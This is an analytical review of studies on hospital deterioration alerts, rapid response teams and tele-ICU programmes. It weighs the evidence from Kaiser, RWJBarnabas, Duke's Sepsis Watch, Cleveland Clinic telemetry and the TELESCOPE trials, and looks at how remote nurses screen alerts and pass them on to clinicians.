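RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the in-hospital death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. RRT activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

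Pennic's article describes the 18% reduction in the odds of death as a reduction in mortality, but the two differ when deaths are this common. A mortality of 23.1% corresponds to odds of 23.1 to 76.9, or 0.300. Reducing these odds by 18% gives 0.246, or a mortality of about 19.8%. The adjusted reduction in mortality is therefore roughly 3.3 percentage points, or 14% of the original risk.

Extra RRT visits are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were 12 more with an activation and about three fewer deaths. If the additional activations had prevented all of those deaths, they would have saved about 27 of every 100 patients they reached. The baseline death rate among high-risk patients was only 23 in 100, so the additional patients would have to have been much sicker than average, and the RRT would have to have saved nearly all of those who would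 otherwise have died.

Something else must have contributed. Alerts may have brought the RRT earlier to patients it would have visited anyway. Ward staff could also see the scores, and the hospitals had trained them to use the system. The researchers credit a combination of education, greater awareness, warnings in the record and automatic messages. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

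Some of the fall in mortality may have nothing to do with the programme, because the study compares patients before and after the rollout, and anything else that improved at these hospitals could have lowered mortality too. The group was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system in 2024. A new record system can change how often staff enter readings, and more frequent entries give a score more chances to cross 60. This could add milder cases to the high-risk group and so lower its mortality. The risk adjustment should correct for some of this, but only to the extent that the record shows how ill patients were.

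Even with the programme running, five in every eight high-risk stays had no RRT activation. The software's rules will have blocked some messages, particularly for patients already in intensive care or receiving comfort care. In other cases, an RRT nurse may have opened the chart or phoned the ward and decided that a full response was unnecessary. If so, sending alerts directly moved the screening from a remote reviewer to the nurse whom the reviewer would otherwise have called.

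### The results beside Kaiser's

The table puts the main studies in order of who received the alert. Its last column covers screening before the alert reached that person.

| Programme | First recipient | Design | Deaths | Screened first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, 2013 | Nurse in charge of the ward | Randomized crossover of wards | No difference | No |
| Duke, 2019 | Bedside nurse | Before and after | Deaths or intensive care transfers unchanged | No |
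| Stanford, 2024 | Nurse and physician | Regression discontinuity | Not part of the main outcome | No |
| CHARTwatch, 2024 | Ward doctors and charge nurse | Before and after, with comparison units | 26% lower, but uncertain against comparison units | No |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | Nurse and physician, or RRT | Non-randomized, alerts sent or not sent | Lower | No |
| CONCERN, 2025 | Whole care team | Cluster-randomized | 36% lower, probably overstated | No |
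| St. Louis, 2014 | RRT | Randomized patients | No difference, but few deaths | No |
| RWJBarnabas, 2026 | RRT | Before and after | Adjusted odds 18% lower | By software rules only |
| Kaiser, 2020 | Remote nurse, then RRT | Staggered rollout | 16% lower after an alert | By the remote nurse, though she may pass on every alert |

The similar results in the last two rows are not enough to conclude that the remote nurses add nothing, because the two programmes measured different outcomes. The adjusted reduction in risk was 16% for Kaiser, which counted deaths within 30 days of the alert, and about 14% for RWJBarnabas, which counted deaths in hospital. If Kaiser's unadjusted hospital deaths are used instead, mortality fell by about four and a half percentage points in both programmes. Kaiser started at 14.4% and RWJBarnabas at 23.1%, so the relative fall was about a third for Kaiser and a fifth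 for RWJBarnabas.

The different starting points also show that the programmes had different patients. Those who scored above 60 in New Jersey were sicker than those who reached an 8% risk in California. A programme that reaches people earlier in their decline might save a larger share of them, whoever reads the alert. The hospitals also differed in how well they had staffed their RRTs beforehand, and Kaiser added RRT nurses along with the remote ones. Kaiser's confidence interval runs from 10% to 22%, so even a perfectly matched comparison could miss a moderate benefit or a small harm from the reviewers.

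The programmes do not seem to have worked in the same way either. Among patients with alerts, intensive care admissions fell at Kaiser and stayed about the same at RWJBarnabas. Unplanned transfers rose by a quarter with CONCERN. Researchers reported fewer deaths in all three programmes. Perhaps each hospital system had a different weakness, and the alerts helped one to treat patients on the ward and another to move them sooner. Some of the reductions in mortality may also come from how the researchers selected and counted their patients.

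### Who has to respond

A remote reviewer does not appear to be necessary. RWJBarnabas and CONCERN both reported fewer deaths with alerts that no remote reviewer screened. RWJBarnabas was not randomized. CONCERN was, but it counted deaths in a way that may have exaggerated the benefit. Because these weaknesses differ, it would take two unrelated errors for both studies to be wrong about the direction of the effect. CHARTwatch and Mount Sinai provide less certain evidence of an effect in the same direction.

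The argument that alerts need an organised response is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. At Duke, the warnings appeared in the record and little else changed. In the first St. Louis trial, the software alerted a ward nurse who was already busy. Most of the more successful programmes specified who would act, but they are also newer, and several used better scores or sent fewer alerts. Duke's system produced 45 false warnings for every useful one, so nurses might have ignored them even if the hospital had planned the response carefully.

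Two sepsis trials in the review by Kosmidis and colleagues delivered alerts differently and had different results. In one, on two intensive care units, the software phoned the charge nurse, who started the standard sepsis evaluation. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower than with an older rule-based detector, but the trial had only 142 patients. In the other, four children's emergency departments made a warning visible to clinicians at randomly ordered times. Early treatment occurred in 39.0% of cases with the warning and 38.9% without it. The trials also differed in patient age and many other respects, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the phone call alone.

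The review also gives a reason to be wary of the more favourable studies. It includes ten evaluations of machine-learning tools in use, only some of them about deterioration. Five of the six non-randomized evaluations found a statistically significant benefit. Only two of the four with random or similar allocation found a favourable result, and one of those was about training nurses, not treating patients. The pattern is similar among the ward studies, where the randomized trials other than CONCERN found no effect on deaths.

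CONCERN is hard to reconcile with the view that the response matters more than the alert, because its hospitals added no new response. The intervention and control units already had the same policies for escalating care, but in the intervention units the icon also showed every member of the team at once that a patient might need escalation. If the mortality result is even partly right, a hospital with a good response already in place may gain from better information alone, whereas at Duke the information was poor and easy to ignore.

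Nobody has worked out which parts of the response matter most. Perry quotes Nahass and colleagues calling for research into which features of rapid response teams lead to a successful rescue. Plausible candidates are the number of nurses on duty, whether they have other patients to care for, and whether they have the authority to call a doctor.

RWJBarnabas's software rules can do some of the remote nurse's work, but they can't interpret the notes. They detect that a patient is receiving comfort care only if someone has entered the order. If the family agreed to comfort care an hour ago and the doctor has only mentioned it in a note, the RRT will still get the alert, and its nurse will have to find the note.

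## Tele-ICU surveillance: before-and-after studies and a randomized trial

Remote staff were monitoring patients in intensive care units (ICUs) long before Kaiser had remote nurses screen software alerts for its wards, so their work has been studied far more. Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, found 26 controlled studies, the earliest from 2000, with about 2.2 million patients in total. The results vary widely. One hospital reported 60% lower odds of death after it introduced a tele-ICU, while several other studies found no clear change.

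### What a tele-ICU centre does

Staff at a tele-ICU centre follow live readings from each bed, and can also open the patient's electronic record and switch on a camera in the room. About 15% of American intensive care beds have such a service, according to *Prolonged Tele-Critical Care Utilization Is Associated With Improved ICU Outcomes* (Nabian, Atallah and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the 70-year-old man with pneumonia is now in intensive care, and at two in the morning his blood pressure starts to fall slowly. The drop is too small to trigger his bedside alarm, but the software at the centre detects the trend and issues an alert. A remote nurse checks his readings from the past few hours and turns on the camera. If he is asleep and the blood pressure cuff has slipped, she may do nothing more. If he looks grey and breathless, she calls his bedside nurse or passes the case to a remote physician,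 who orders treatment or phones a doctor on site.

The remote nurse in this example filters alerts, which is probably safer in an ICU than on a ward because she is only a second check. The camera also gives her information that isn't in the chart.

Tele-ICU staff do more than screen alerts. Remote physicians may review new admissions at night or lead rounds by video. Remote staff may also check routine precautions, such as whether immobile patients are getting treatment to prevent blood clots, and tell each unit how often it meets the standard. Any of these could lower mortality without alerts, so the studies are hard to use as evidence about alert screening.

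Hospitals also differ in how much authority they give remote physicians. In 12 of the 26 studies that Pscheidl and colleagues reviewed, remote staff both gave advice and made treatment decisions. In seven they only gave advice, and in one they only made decisions. Two studies had other rules, and four did not report any. Where remote physicians can only advise, someone has to find a local doctor to write the order, even at night.

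Kaiser's Northern California region has a tele-ICU as well as its ward programme. Kaiser Permanente's *TeleCritical Care* describes three hubs that operate from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. They have 73 intensivists (doctors who specialise in intensive care) and only 12 nurses, so the tele-ICU's main purpose is presumably to have specialists make decisions overnight, whereas the ward programme relies on remote nurses to read charts and make calls. The tele-ICU's director says mortality and length of stay have fallen at the hospitals that use it.

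### Before-and-after studies

Eighteen of the 23 non-randomized studies in the Pscheidl review compared patients treated before a tele-ICU opened with patients treated afterwards, so any improvements they found may have had other causes.

*Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality* (Thomas, Lucke and colleagues, 2009) studied six ICUs at five American hospitals. Hospital mortality fell from 12.0% to 9.9%. After adjustment for severity of illness, the risk of death was 15% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 29% lower to 3% higher. The study is usually considered negative, although its estimate is almost the same as the 16% in Kaiser's ward study. Kaiser's study had about ten times as many patients, so its confidence interval was much narrower.

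In the Thomas study, local physicians gave the remote team full authority to treat only 31% of patients. For the rest, the team could intervene only when the patient's life was in danger. Kim notes in *Does remote ICU monitoring improve mortality and length of stay?* that the remote staff also lacked real-time access to doctors' orders and progress notes, and that the units had to fax notes to them daily. Without that access, remote staff can see that a patient's blood pressure is falling but not whether a doctor has already responded. Even so, sicker patients were more likely to survive with the tele-ICU, while less sick patients did no better or did worse.

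The most favourable result comes from an academic medical centre, where Lilly, Cody and colleagues found that staff followed best practice more often and patients had fewer preventable complications after the tele-ICU began (*Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients*, 2011). According to *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care*, a systematic review, the adjusted odds of dying were 60% lower in hospital and 63% lower in intensive care. In a unit where 10% of patients had been dying, a 63% reduction in the odds would lower mortality to about 4%.

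Few changes to hospital care have an effect that large. The researchers called their intervention a "reengineering" of critical care, so the remote centre was only one part of what changed. Better adherence to best practice does not seem to explain the whole effect either, because the estimate for deaths in intensive care already adjusts for adherence and complications. Lilly and other colleagues later studied 118,990 patients at several centres and found a much smaller reduction in the rate of hospital death, 16%.

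Deaths in intensive care can also be a misleading measure. In Sadaka and colleagues' *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* (2013), the share of patients who died in intensive care fell from 7.9% to 3.8% after a tele-ICU opened, but the share who died in hospital after leaving intensive care rose from 0.9% to 3.1%. Total hospital mortality therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.9%, about half as much as mortality in intensive care. The unit may have started moving dying patients to a ward sooner or discharged some patients too early.

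A before-and-after study is stronger if it measures the trend before the change and compares later results with a projection of that trend. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (2026) did this for 26,684 patients in three Japanese units and found lower mortality, fewer complications and lower costs than projected. As in Kaiser's ward study, some other change at the time of the launch could still have contributed.

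### Studies with comparison hospitals or units

In a 2014 study of eight hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Nassar and colleagues compared tele-ICU units with units that did not have the service over the same period. HealthExec reported the study under the title *VA ICU telemedicine intervention has no impact on mortality, length of stay*. The odds of death within 30 days were 10% higher with the tele-ICU, with an interval from 18% lower to 47% higher. The interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit, but it does rule out anything like the 60% reduction at the academic centre.

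Kahn and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2016, using records from Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for older people. The tele-ICU group had 292,636 patients and the comparison group had 830,927. The average effect was small, and later papers disagree about its direction. Nabian and colleagues cite the study as showing that mortality improved overall. Pscheidl and colleagues give a risk ratio of 1.04 for death within 90 days, which would mean 4% more deaths with a tele-ICU. They may have inverted the ratio, because a 4% reduction would also give about 1.04 if the comparison group's risk were divided by the tele-ICU group's.

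The variation between hospitals matters more than the average. According to Nabian and colleagues' summary, mortality improved at 12% of hospitals, worsened at 6% and did not change at 81%. If tele-ICUs had no effect anywhere, a conventional significance test would still show an improvement at about 2.5% of hospitals and a deterioration at another 2.5%. The reported 12% and 6% are both well above that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. However, mortality at a hospital can change for many reasons besides a tele-ICU.

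A study of 153,987 patients at the Cleveland Clinic health system was more favourable. According to the medical news site MDedge, patients with tele-ICU care had 18% lower odds of death within 30 days and spent 1.6 fewer days in intensive care. The comparison patients were in units without an intensivist on site around the clock, so the result may partly reflect access to a specialist at night. The lead author, Chiedozie Udeh, works at the clinic, which runs the service. Pscheidl and colleagues included what appears to be the published version, with 151,780 patients, but left its results out of their main analysis because they considered the adjustment missing or inadequate.

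#### Long-term use in Veterans Affairs hospitals

Nabian and colleagues studied whether tele-ICUs in the VA work better after several years. They analysed 193,367 intensive care stays between 2012 and 2019 at 35 hospitals, all with a tele-ICU. For each hospital, they divided the actual number of deaths by the number a statistical model predicted from the patients' first 24 hours. They compared this ratio between hospitals that had used the service for different lengths of time.

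The ratio was 18% lower after more than five years of use than after five years or less (p = 0.04). With a cut-off of four years, it was 13% lower, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The researchers tried every cut-off from one to seven years, which gave them several chances to find a significant result. The estimates at four and five years are also too similar to show a distinct change in the fifth year. When the researchers treated years of use as a continuous variable, the downward trend in mortality was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The evidence for shorter stays was stronger.

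Only hospitals that joined early could have more than five years of use by 2019. The programme had six hospitals in 2011 and 12 in 2012, and the other 23 joined later. If the early ones were larger, keener or better run, their lower mortality might have nothing to do with how long they had used the tele-ICU. The study also included no hospitals that never had a tele-ICU, so it can't show what would have happened without one.

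Philips funded the study and makes the tele-ICU software that the hospitals used, and the researchers used the company's own models to predict deaths. Three of the nine authors work for Philips, and the other six work for the VA's tele-ICU programme, which the study evaluated. These ties don't make the result wrong, but they are a reason to want an independent analysis with a comparison group.

| Study | Patients | Comparison | Mortality with tele-ICU |
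|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 2009 | 4,142 | Before and after | Hospital risk 15% lower, not significant |
| Lilly, 2011 | 6,290 | Before and after | Hospital odds 60% lower |
| Sadaka, 2013 | 2,823 | Before and after | Hospital odds 24% lower, not significant |
| Lilly, 2014 | 118,990 | Before and after | Hospital death rate 16% lower |
| Nassar, 2014 | 6,939 | Before and after, with comparison units | 30-day odds 10% higher, not significant |
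| Kahn, 2016 | 1,123,563 | Patients with and without tele-ICU, nationally | 90-day difference of about 4%, direction disputed |
| Cleveland Clinic | 153,987 | Patients with and without tele-ICU | 30-day odds 18% lower |
| Nabian, 2025 | 193,367 | Longer and shorter use | ICU deaths relative to prediction 18% lower after five years |

Only Nassar and Kahn, in separate studies, set out to compare adopters with similar non-adopters, and they found the least benefit. This suggests that the before-and-after studies overstate the effect. However, Pscheidl and colleagues rate the 2011 Lilly study at moderate risk of bias, the best rating for any non-randomized study of ICU mortality in their review, and the Nassar and Kahn studies at critical risk. Their ratings cover missing data and patient selection as well as the choice of comparison group. Whichever studies are more reliable, the non-randomized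 evidence leaves the size of any benefit very uncertain.

### TELESCOPE and the other randomized trials

The first two randomized trials in the Pscheidl review, both from Germany, used a stepped-wedge design, in which units start telemedicine in random order. Despite the randomization, the patients who got telemedicine were sicker in both trials, which made the comparison less fair. In the trial by Marx and colleagues (2022), the raw risk of death in intensive care was more than twice as high with telemedicine. After adjustment for age and severity, the odds of death were 28% higher, with an interval that included no effect. In the smaller trial, called ERIC, units around Berlin met standards of care better with telemedicine, but there was no clear difference in deaths after 180 days.

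The third trial, TELESCOPE, is the most informative. In *Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients*, Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues (2024) randomized 30 Brazilian ICUs to usual care or remote support. They chose units without regular daily rounds by a qualified intensivist, where remote expertise seemed most likely to help.

Each weekday, a remote intensivist led a video round with the local staff, reviewing each patient's problems and recommending treatment. The remote team also met monthly with the unit's leaders to discuss the unit's performance, and supplied 19 treatment protocols. The main outcome, measured in 15,230 patients, was length of stay in intensive care.

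The programme did not shorten stays. Patients stayed an average of 8.1 days with remote support and 7.1 days without it. After adjustment, stays were 8.2% longer with remote support (95% confidence interval, 5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of 1.5 days. A 5.4% reduction would be only about 0.4 days, so the trial is good evidence against a large reduction in length of stay.

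The evidence on deaths is much less conclusive. Critical Care Reviews, a website that analyses intensive care trials, gives hospital mortality as 41.6% with remote support and 40.2% without. After adjustment, mortality was 1.2 percentage points lower with remote support, with an interval from 4.2 points lower to 1.9 higher. That interval includes a reduction as large as the 3.8 points Kaiser reported for its ward patients.

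The trial also took place under difficult conditions. Nearly three quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the researchers gave their COVID-19 protocols to both groups. Patients received remote rounds on 68% of the intended days, and only 62% of the monthly meetings took place. Length of stay is also a poor measure in a crowded hospital, because patients who are ready to leave intensive care have to stay until a ward bed is free.

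TELESCOPE tested scheduled advice without continuous remote monitoring, so there were no alerts for remote nurses to screen. If a patient began to deteriorate at two on a Sunday morning, the next scheduled round would be more than a day away. The trial doesn't settle whether remote surveillance works, because a unit that gained nothing from weekday discussions of each patient could still benefit from having someone watch the monitors at night.

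#### The follow-up trial

The same group has since run TELESCOPE 2 (NCT05960994), a stepped-wedge trial in 25 Brazilian ICUs. According to Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices in intensive care*, the trial began in January 2024, and the researchers expected to finish collecting data by 31 January 2026.

Dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues did not appear to have published any results from the trial by early December 2026. On 23 October they published their *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* (2026), which they had completed before closing the database. Fixing the plan in advance makes it harder to choose a method that happens to give a favourable answer. With at least 18,750 patients, the trial should be able to detect a 1.1-day reduction in the length of stay in intensive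 care.

The new programme keeps the remote rounds and adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, along with more frequent meetings about safety and management. Every weekday, staff also discuss "watcher patients", such as those who need high doses of drugs to maintain their blood pressure. This is closer to surveillance than anything in the first trial, but it still relies on scheduled meetings instead of alerts. A positive result would support the whole package without showing what the remote nurses contributed.

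### Authority to act

Results may differ between studies partly because the remote physicians had different amounts of authority. Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* by pooling 20 studies with 477,637 patients. Where remote staff could make decisions, the risk of death in intensive care was 18% lower with a tele-ICU (interval 6% to 29%). Where they could only advise, there was no advantage, and patients stayed in intensive care slightly longer.

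The explanation is plausible, because a remote physician who can order fluids for the man with falling blood pressure doesn't have to spend time finding and persuading a local doctor. If authority matters this much, programmes like Kaiser's ward service may have less effect, since their remote nurses act mainly by making phone calls.

But the hospitals chose how much authority to delegate, and those that let remote physicians write orders may also have had better shared records, more willing staff or more to gain. The pooled result is for deaths in intensive care, the measure that looked too favourable in Sadaka's study. Pscheidl and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Kalvelage analysis, later judged the studies too different to combine.

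Evidence from within individual programmes does not clearly support the theory either. Sadaka and colleagues found similar results whether the remote physician had limited or full authority to give orders. *Managed Critical Care* found 25% higher odds of death among patients who received more remote intervention, but suggests that remote staff were intervening more for the sickest patients. Neither study is strong enough to dismiss the role of authority, but both give reason to be cautious about the 18% reduction.

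Critical Care Reviews suggests the remote teams' limited authority as one reason for TELESCOPE's result. This explanation came after the fact, and the trial could not test it because every remote team had the same advisory role. A fair test would randomize units to remote physicians who can give orders or to ones who can only advise. Pscheidl and colleagues looked for studies that compared one form of intensive care telemedicine with another and found none.

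### Speed, staffing and acceptance

Faster responses to alerts are another possible explanation, and the one most relevant to remote surveillance. Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues cite the 2014 Lilly study as evidence that units respond to alarms faster once they have a tele-ICU. That evidence is observational, and hospitals that answer alarms quickly probably do other things well too. No trial in the Pscheidl review set out to vary response speed alone.

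In the 2011 Lilly study, the odds of dying in hospital with the tele-ICU were 67% lower for patients admitted after 8 p.m. and 21% lower for those admitted in the daytime. A larger benefit at night makes sense if fewer doctors are nearby. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference, so it could be due to chance.

Units with poor results may also have more room to improve. A 2019 meta-analysis by Fusaro, Becker and Scurlock found that tele-ICUs reduced deaths in units where mortality had been higher than predicted, but not where it had been lower. The researchers suggest in *Tele-ICU Leads to Overall Reduction in ICU Mortality*, a news report on their work, that the benefit shrinks gradually as a unit's starting mortality falls. This might explain why Nassar saw no effect in VA hospitals, where Nabian and colleagues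 later found fewer deaths than predicted.

Fusaro and colleagues tested their explanation against data, but a unit that starts a tele-ICU after an unusually bad year would probably have recovered anyway. TELESCOPE also counts against their explanation. Its usual-care units had about 7% more deaths than predicted and no regular intensivist rounds, so they should have been good candidates for remote support, but it brought no clear benefit in the trial.

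Nabian and colleagues propose that local staff need years to accept a tele-ICU, which would explain why mortality was lower only after long use. They did not measure acceptance, so this is a guess. An earlier meta-analysis, which they cite, found no link between the length of a tele-ICU programme and deaths in intensive care. In TELESCOPE, local staff accepted 74% of about 152,000 recommendations, but outcomes did not improve. The advice may have been too minor to matter, or the units may have lacked the staff and equipment to act on it well.

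Giving remote staff a specific job may also matter. mHealthIntelligence's *Telehealth did not reduce death risk linked to mechanical ventilation* describes a 2024 study in which having a tele-ICU available did not reduce deaths among patients on ventilators. By contrast, Nabian and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which tele-ICU staff led daily rounds devoted to ventilator care. Patients spent less time on ventilators than expected, and fewer died in intensive care. The two studies differed in other ways and neither randomized patients, so the comparison is only suggestive. Because the 2014 programme used scheduled rounds, its results provide little evidence about the value of screening alerts.

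## What observers and staff report from inside these systems

Evidence about the review process itself consists of a few published counts and some interviews and fieldwork, mostly from systems that only partly resemble Kaiser's. Studies of mortality and length of stay reveal little about this process.

### Alerts passed on, dismissed and missed

The most complete counts come from the Cleveland Clinic, which moved heart-rhythm monitoring for patients outside intensive care to a separate site. Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published results from its first 13 months, March 2014 to April 2015, in JAMA in 2016. The staff are technicians, not nurses, and they watch live readings instead of risk scores. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that one technician may monitor up to 48 patients. According to The Hospitalist, the technicians dismiss unimportant alarms and ask hospital staff to act on the rest.

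Earlier studies of heart monitors on ordinary wards had found that more than 90% of alarms had no immediate clinical relevance. ChristianaCare's *Followup study affirms safety of reducing cardiac telemetry use outside ICU* re-examined the 78 alarms, about 1% of the total, that researchers had considered real. Only one signalled a life-threatening problem, which passed without treatment.

Cleveland's wards still got many calls. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports 99,048 patients monitored and 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 a day for each unit. Kaiser's programme produces about two alerts a day for a whole hospital. According to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*, around 42% of Cleveland's notifications concerned loose leads and similar interruptions to the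 signal, which leaves about ten a day per unit for everything else. The calls about loose leads are useful too, because staff cannot see a dangerous rhythm when a patient's monitor has stopped working.

Cleveland also counted misses, which Kaiser has never done publicly. During the 13 months, the hospitals' emergency response teams went to 3,243 patients. In 979 cases, the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour, so the technicians had something to notice. They detected the problem and accurately notified hospital staff in 772 of those cases (79%), but not in the other 207. The Hospitalist applies the 79% to all 3,243 emergencies, which makes the unit look much better than it was. The clinic says the rate later rose to 84%. The 79% figure also excludes any patient who deteriorated without an emergency call after a technician wrongly dismissed their alarm.

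The technicians could also call an emergency team directly, before a patient collapsed. They did this for 105 patients, 27 of whom went on to have a cardiac arrest, and staff resuscitated 25 of the 27. Cantillon concludes that a patient his technicians call about has roughly a one in four chance of an arrest, but that rate applies to those 105 patients, not to the 410,534 notifications. The clinic compares its 93% resuscitation rate with a national survival rate of about 24%, but the 93% counts patients whose circulation returned, some of whom may have died later in hospital.

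Cardiac arrests hardly changed, from 126 in the previous 13 months to 122. Over the same period, Cleveland began requiring doctors to give a standard reason for monitoring a patient, and the number of low-risk patients on monitors fell by 15.5%. The clinic therefore cut unnecessary alarms with no visible harm, but the new rule was partly responsible. Its account omits how many alarms technicians dismissed, so the effect of their filtering is unknown.

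There are few other counts. In the emergency department study, bedside nurses passed on about 55% of sepsis warnings. The closest tele-ICU figure is from TELESCOPE, in which local staff accepted 74% of the recommendations made during scheduled rounds.

Duke's newer deterioration alerts go to nurses who work in the hospital. At Duke University Hospital, the software sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays between late May 2025 and mid-April 2026, nearly three per stay. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports a rate of 8.7 a day, but the total works out to about 12 a day. The rate probably fell when the institute, at the nurses' request, lengthened the pause between notifications and excluded patients receiving comfort care.

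Duke Raleigh, a smaller hospital, gets 2.3 notifications a day. Suppose the 70-year-old man with pneumonia were there, on a unit that monitors patients more closely than a general ward. A rounding nurse would get a page with his risk category and the time of the prediction, but no reason for it. She would read his chart, then see him. If he was deteriorating, she would call the RRT and confer with the senior physician. If she was only concerned, she would tell the physician on call and his bedside nurse. Either way, she would write a note and keep him on her rounds for the next 24 hours.

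This arrangement keeps the chart review and removes the remote nurse's main handicap, which is not being able to see the patient. However, each hospital needs its own nurses to do it. The Duke Raleigh team is comparing the number of pages with the number of notes, which should give a rough count of how many alerts lead to anything.

### Phoning the emergency department at Duke

For sepsis, Duke had already tried something closer to Kaiser's model, putting a nurse between the software and the doctors because its ward nurses had ignored pop-up warnings. Sepsis Watch went live in Duke University Hospital's emergency department on 5 November 2018. The software estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. A rapid response team (RRT) nurse elsewhere in the hospital followed the results on a tablet, read the charts of patients at high risk and phoned the attending physician,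 the senior doctor responsible for them. If the physician agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse tracked whether the patient got the standard tests and antibiotics.

At first the nurses had to call about every alert. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports a daily average of 14 patients who met the criteria for sepsis and seven more at high risk. The designers had agreed that one nurse could ideally handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, so the usual workload was well within that capacity.

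Two research teams studied these calls. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight RRT nurses and seven emergency physicians in person, for about 35 minutes each, during the first six months. The researchers came from the group that built the system, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped design it. Elish and Watkins wrote the other study, *Repairing Innovation*, for the research institute Data & Society. Elish, an anthropologist, spent days shadowing and interviewing the nurses and doctors.

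#### Calls about what the doctor already knows

The physicians complained most sharply about calls that told them nothing new. After ordering blood cultures, one physician could predict a call about an hour later. The software's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect an infection, so some alerts reflected the doctor's own suspicion. A useful call had to come after the physician had seen the patient but before they had diagnosed sepsis or started treatment. That interval can be short in a busy emergency department.

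Physicians preferred the phone calls to pop-ups, which they tended to ignore. They said a person on the phone got their attention at once and caused less alarm fatigue. But one physician described every such call as "completely disruptive to workflow".

In response to the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call when doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treating it. The nurses went from relaying every alert to filtering out the obvious cases because the people they called asked for it. Kaiser's nurses may have ended up in a similar position, which would explain why accounts of their work conflict, but Duke's experience doesn't prove this.

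This kind of filtering loses little if the chart records the treatment correctly. The physicians also complained about patients the system had missed. One recalled at least two who had gone to intensive care without any call. The interviews don't establish whether the software gave no alert or a nurse failed to pass one on, and a doctor in the emergency department couldn't tell which had happened.

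#### Tact, and the time it takes

Nurses called senior doctors to tell them which patients to worry about, which reversed the usual order of authority. The two groups worked in different parts of the hospital and mostly didn't know each other. One nurse's reaction to the plan was "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*).

The nurses worked out their own methods for calling physicians. They avoided calling during shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they asked physicians how they were doing to gauge their moods. Many mentioned a detail from the chart early in the call to show that they had looked at the patient's case. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, told Wired that they gathered information "to arm ourselves for that phone call".

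At Duke, chart review helped the nurse judge the alert and gave her something to tell a sceptical doctor. She often needed this because nobody could tell her why the software had given a patient a high score. According to the Wired article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, one nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. A reviewer who gives a mistaken explanation could lead the doctor to look for the wrong problem.

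The tactics that made nurses' calls welcome also used up some of the warning time. Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses often waited for more results to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call. If the physician was resuscitating a patient, reaching them could take another hour or two. Nurses also waited so they could discuss several patients from the same part of the department in one call. Hao describes them making only one call a day about all the high-risk patients. If that were literally true, many calls would come too late, since the software looks only four hours ahead. The interviews suggest that nurses called more often and discussed fewer patients each time.

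The nurses mostly liked the work. They enjoyed the detective side of it, and one preferred it to turning and lifting patients on the unit. Their accounts show little sign of the boredom that laboratory studies of rare targets would predict. But the role was a few months old, and the nurses took turns at it alongside their other duties. One nurse suggested keeping the role voluntary.

#### Whether the calls helped patients

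Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™* reports that compliance with the three-hour treatment standard during the pilot was double the average for the previous two years. This is a before-and-after comparison of a process measure. The launch also brought sepsis training for nurses and weekly compliance reports, either of which could have contributed to the increase.

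According to Royer (2020), Elish and Watkins wondered whether the phone calls may instead have improved care by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, regardless of how useful the alerts were. One physician interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues described imagining the Sepsis Watch staff looking down from upstairs, and waiting for their call. If Elish and Watkins are right, the nurses deserve much of the credit, but their skill in reading charts might have contributed little, and a daily reminder about sepsis could have had a similar effect.

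The interviews can't establish which of these explanations is right. A physician knows which calls were annoying and which led to a change of treatment, but not what would have happened to the same patient without the call. Nurses are more likely to remember an alert that proved right than one a doctor declined to act on. Opinions also differed by role. The nurses, who ran the system and had data on its success, thought it worked well, while the physicians who took the calls were less sure. Interviews with fifteen people at one hospital can show that repeated calls irritate doctors, but they can't be used to estimate how many patients benefited.

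### Who is responsible after the call

At Duke the physician made the final decision, and the nurses accepted this. One said she did not argue if the doctor wasn't worried, because the doctor knew the patient and she was only looking at a screen. Another said she would find it hard to press for antibiotics with physicians who didn't know who she was. Their restraint is understandable, but if the doctor is wrong and the nurse gives way at the first refusal, the call does not help the patient.

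Early in the programme, some physicians also asked the nurses whether they could be sued if they decided against treatment after a call and the patient then developed sepsis. The call creates evidence that somebody warned them. The same concern arose in Kaiser's pilot about scores on a dashboard.

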